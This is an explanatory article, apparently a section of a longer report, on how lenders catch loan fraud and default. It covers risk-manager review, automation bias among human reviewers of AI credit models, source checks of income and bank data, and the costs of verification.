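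The bank rewarded loan officers for lending more, while risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame for high defaults. The risk managers never met the borrowers, but they received electronic copies of the documents, such as the income statement and the property appraisal, and could question the loan officer.

Whether a loan needed a risk manager depended on its rating and its size relative to the property's value. In May 2009 the bank extended the requirement to more loans, so Berg could compare defaults before and after the change, and on either side of the new cutoff. Among loans worth 90% to 100% of the property's value, those rated 5 didn't need a risk manager, and 4.36% defaulted within two years. Loans rated 6 looked riskier but did need one, and only 2.54% defaulted.

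After allowing for other differences, Berg estimated that risk managers reduced the odds of default by almost 60% in the before-and-after comparison and by 66% in the comparison around the line. The journal version, *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015), also reports a reduction of more than half.

Loan officers might have changed their entries to avoid the review, which would have moved some bad loans into the group that risk managers didn't see. Berg corrected for this using the figures the officers first entered. The estimated reduction fell only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

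Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. If 5% of all those applicants would have defaulted, and 2.5% of the approved ones did, then about 15% of the refused applicants must have been people who would have defaulted (0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 5%). Berg gives the same figure for refused loans. On this calculation, refusing a fifth of the applicants screened out about three-fifths of those who would have defaulted.

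Some of the benefit may have come from deterrence. In slides for a talk, Berg compared risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against making someone a saint. That official knew no more than anyone else but had different incentives, and his presence was enough to discourage weak cases. Berg found no sign that the effect depended on the loan officer's experience, which supports the idea that incentives mattered more than skill.

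The study measured defaults, not fraud. In one example, the risk manager refused a couple who wanted to buy an old house and hadn't allowed for the cost of repairs. Every figure in their application could have been true. The results show that a reviewer with documents and a reason to object can improve lending, but not that such a reviewer would recognise a good forgery. Experian's fraud chief considers it nearly impossible to spot one by eye.

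### When reviewers follow the model

A human reviewer adds little protection if they just accept the model's recommendation. The tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

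The evidence for automation bias is weaker for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. The other four all tested experts on work that resembled their own.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that participants trusted the AI too little. They asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. But they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory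 AI as a fair one, so their scepticism didn't protect applicants from bad advice. A lender needs reviewers who disagree when the model is wrong, and frequent disagreement alone doesn't show that they do.

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, found that people and an algorithm working together made better decisions on real loan applications than either did alone. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the gain came from a fairly small number of corrections. Reviewers were better at choosing what to correct when they could see the algorithm's reasons, especially when those reasons seemed to contradict each other, but too much disagreement made decisions worse.

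*Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025) describes a related experiment with a Chinese microlender. When people assessed a large set of data alone, 10.6% of loans defaulted, compared with 5.2% when the AI did so alone and 3.1% when people also had the AI's explanations. Neither report gives the number of applicants who had lied. The results suggest that explanations help reviewers spot contradictions, but a false record without contradictions would give them much less evidence that it was false.

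Showing people more information doesn't always help them find false inputs. *Credit where credit is due*, from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, describes an experiment that tested whether consumers could identify errors behind a credit decision. AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions* reports that listing the data used made incorrect inputs harder to spot, though it helped people challenge faulty reasoning. The participants weren't lending staff, but the result is a reason to test whether a reviewer's screen helps them spot false inputs before relying on it.

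Incentives can also affect how much reviewers check. In a study of loan officers by Jung, of the University of Illinois, performance pay led officers to put more effort into screening and removed a bias in favour of men. But when officers had help from generative AI, they were more likely to accept its suggestions to approve poor loans for applicants with male names.

This work is harder because fraud is rare. When only 13% of flagged applications are manipulated, a reviewer who clears every flagged application will be right 87% of the time. TechDispatch (2025), a data-protection publication, recommends giving reviewers enough time and training, and warns organisations against using them as scapegoats when a system fails. A lender could also put known false records among the flagged cases to measure how many its reviewers catch.

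### Checking facts at the source

A source check gets information from someone other than the applicant. With the applicant's consent, a lender can get account data directly from a bank, income from the tax authority or salary from an employer. The applicant can then no longer change the feature just by typing a different number or editing a payslip. A complete credit record would show which of the two applicants who state debts of 15 owes 20.

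Australian broker associations favour such checks, support wider access to bank data and want income data from the tax office. Sending this data directly to lenders could matter a great deal because brokers arrange 81.6% of new home loans in Australia, and clients and brokers would have fewer opportunities to alter documents. Blake Buchanan of Specialist Finance Group told Martin that comparisons with bank and tax records catch even false payslips produced with real payroll software. These are industry opinions, and Martin's articles don't report a trial that measured how much fraud the checks prevent.

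To save money, a lender may check only the applications its detector flags. Suppose a perfect source check costs $20. Checking all 100,000 applications would cost $2 million, while checking only the 2,780 flagged ones would cost $55,600 but miss 200 manipulated applications. Checking the unflagged applications too would cost about $9,700 for each additional manipulated application found. After attackers adapt, the detector misses 700 manipulated applications, and the cost of finding each one this way falls to about $2,800. Checking every application is therefore most valuable when the detector is weak, but a lender whose data on outcomes is late and incomplete may not know that its detector has weakened.

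Some honest people can't pass a source check. A person paid in cash may have few bank deposits, and a recent immigrant may have no local tax record. A self-employed person's last tax return may be a poor guide to this year's income. Others may not want to give a lender access to every transaction. A lender that refuses everyone who can't pass the check prevents some fraud but also excludes people who would have repaid.

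A lender could let such applicants send documents instead, but dishonest applicants would choose that option too. Suppose documents come with all 1,000 manipulated applications and 10% of the 99,000 honest ones. The lender would have 10,900 applications to examine closely, of which 9% would be manipulated, compared with 1% of all applications. This would help it decide where to assign reviewers. But 91% of the people who chose documents would still be honest, so that choice would be a poor reason to refuse anyone.

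The source may also be wrong. An employer can confirm a false salary for a friend, and an accountant can help a client report income that doesn't exist. A lender can make this harder by comparing independent sources, since a real salary should also appear in the bank account and the tax record. A payslip that matches the employer's letter is much weaker evidence, because the same person may have produced both.

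Even accurate data can mislead. Malkin warns that some applicants arrange real transactions to give a false impression of their income, and that genuine figures can be incomplete. In the Minnesota mortgage case, as the government described it, a longer account history would have shown overdrafts that the genuine bank balance did not. A reviewer would still have had to read that history and ask how the borrower planned to make the payments.
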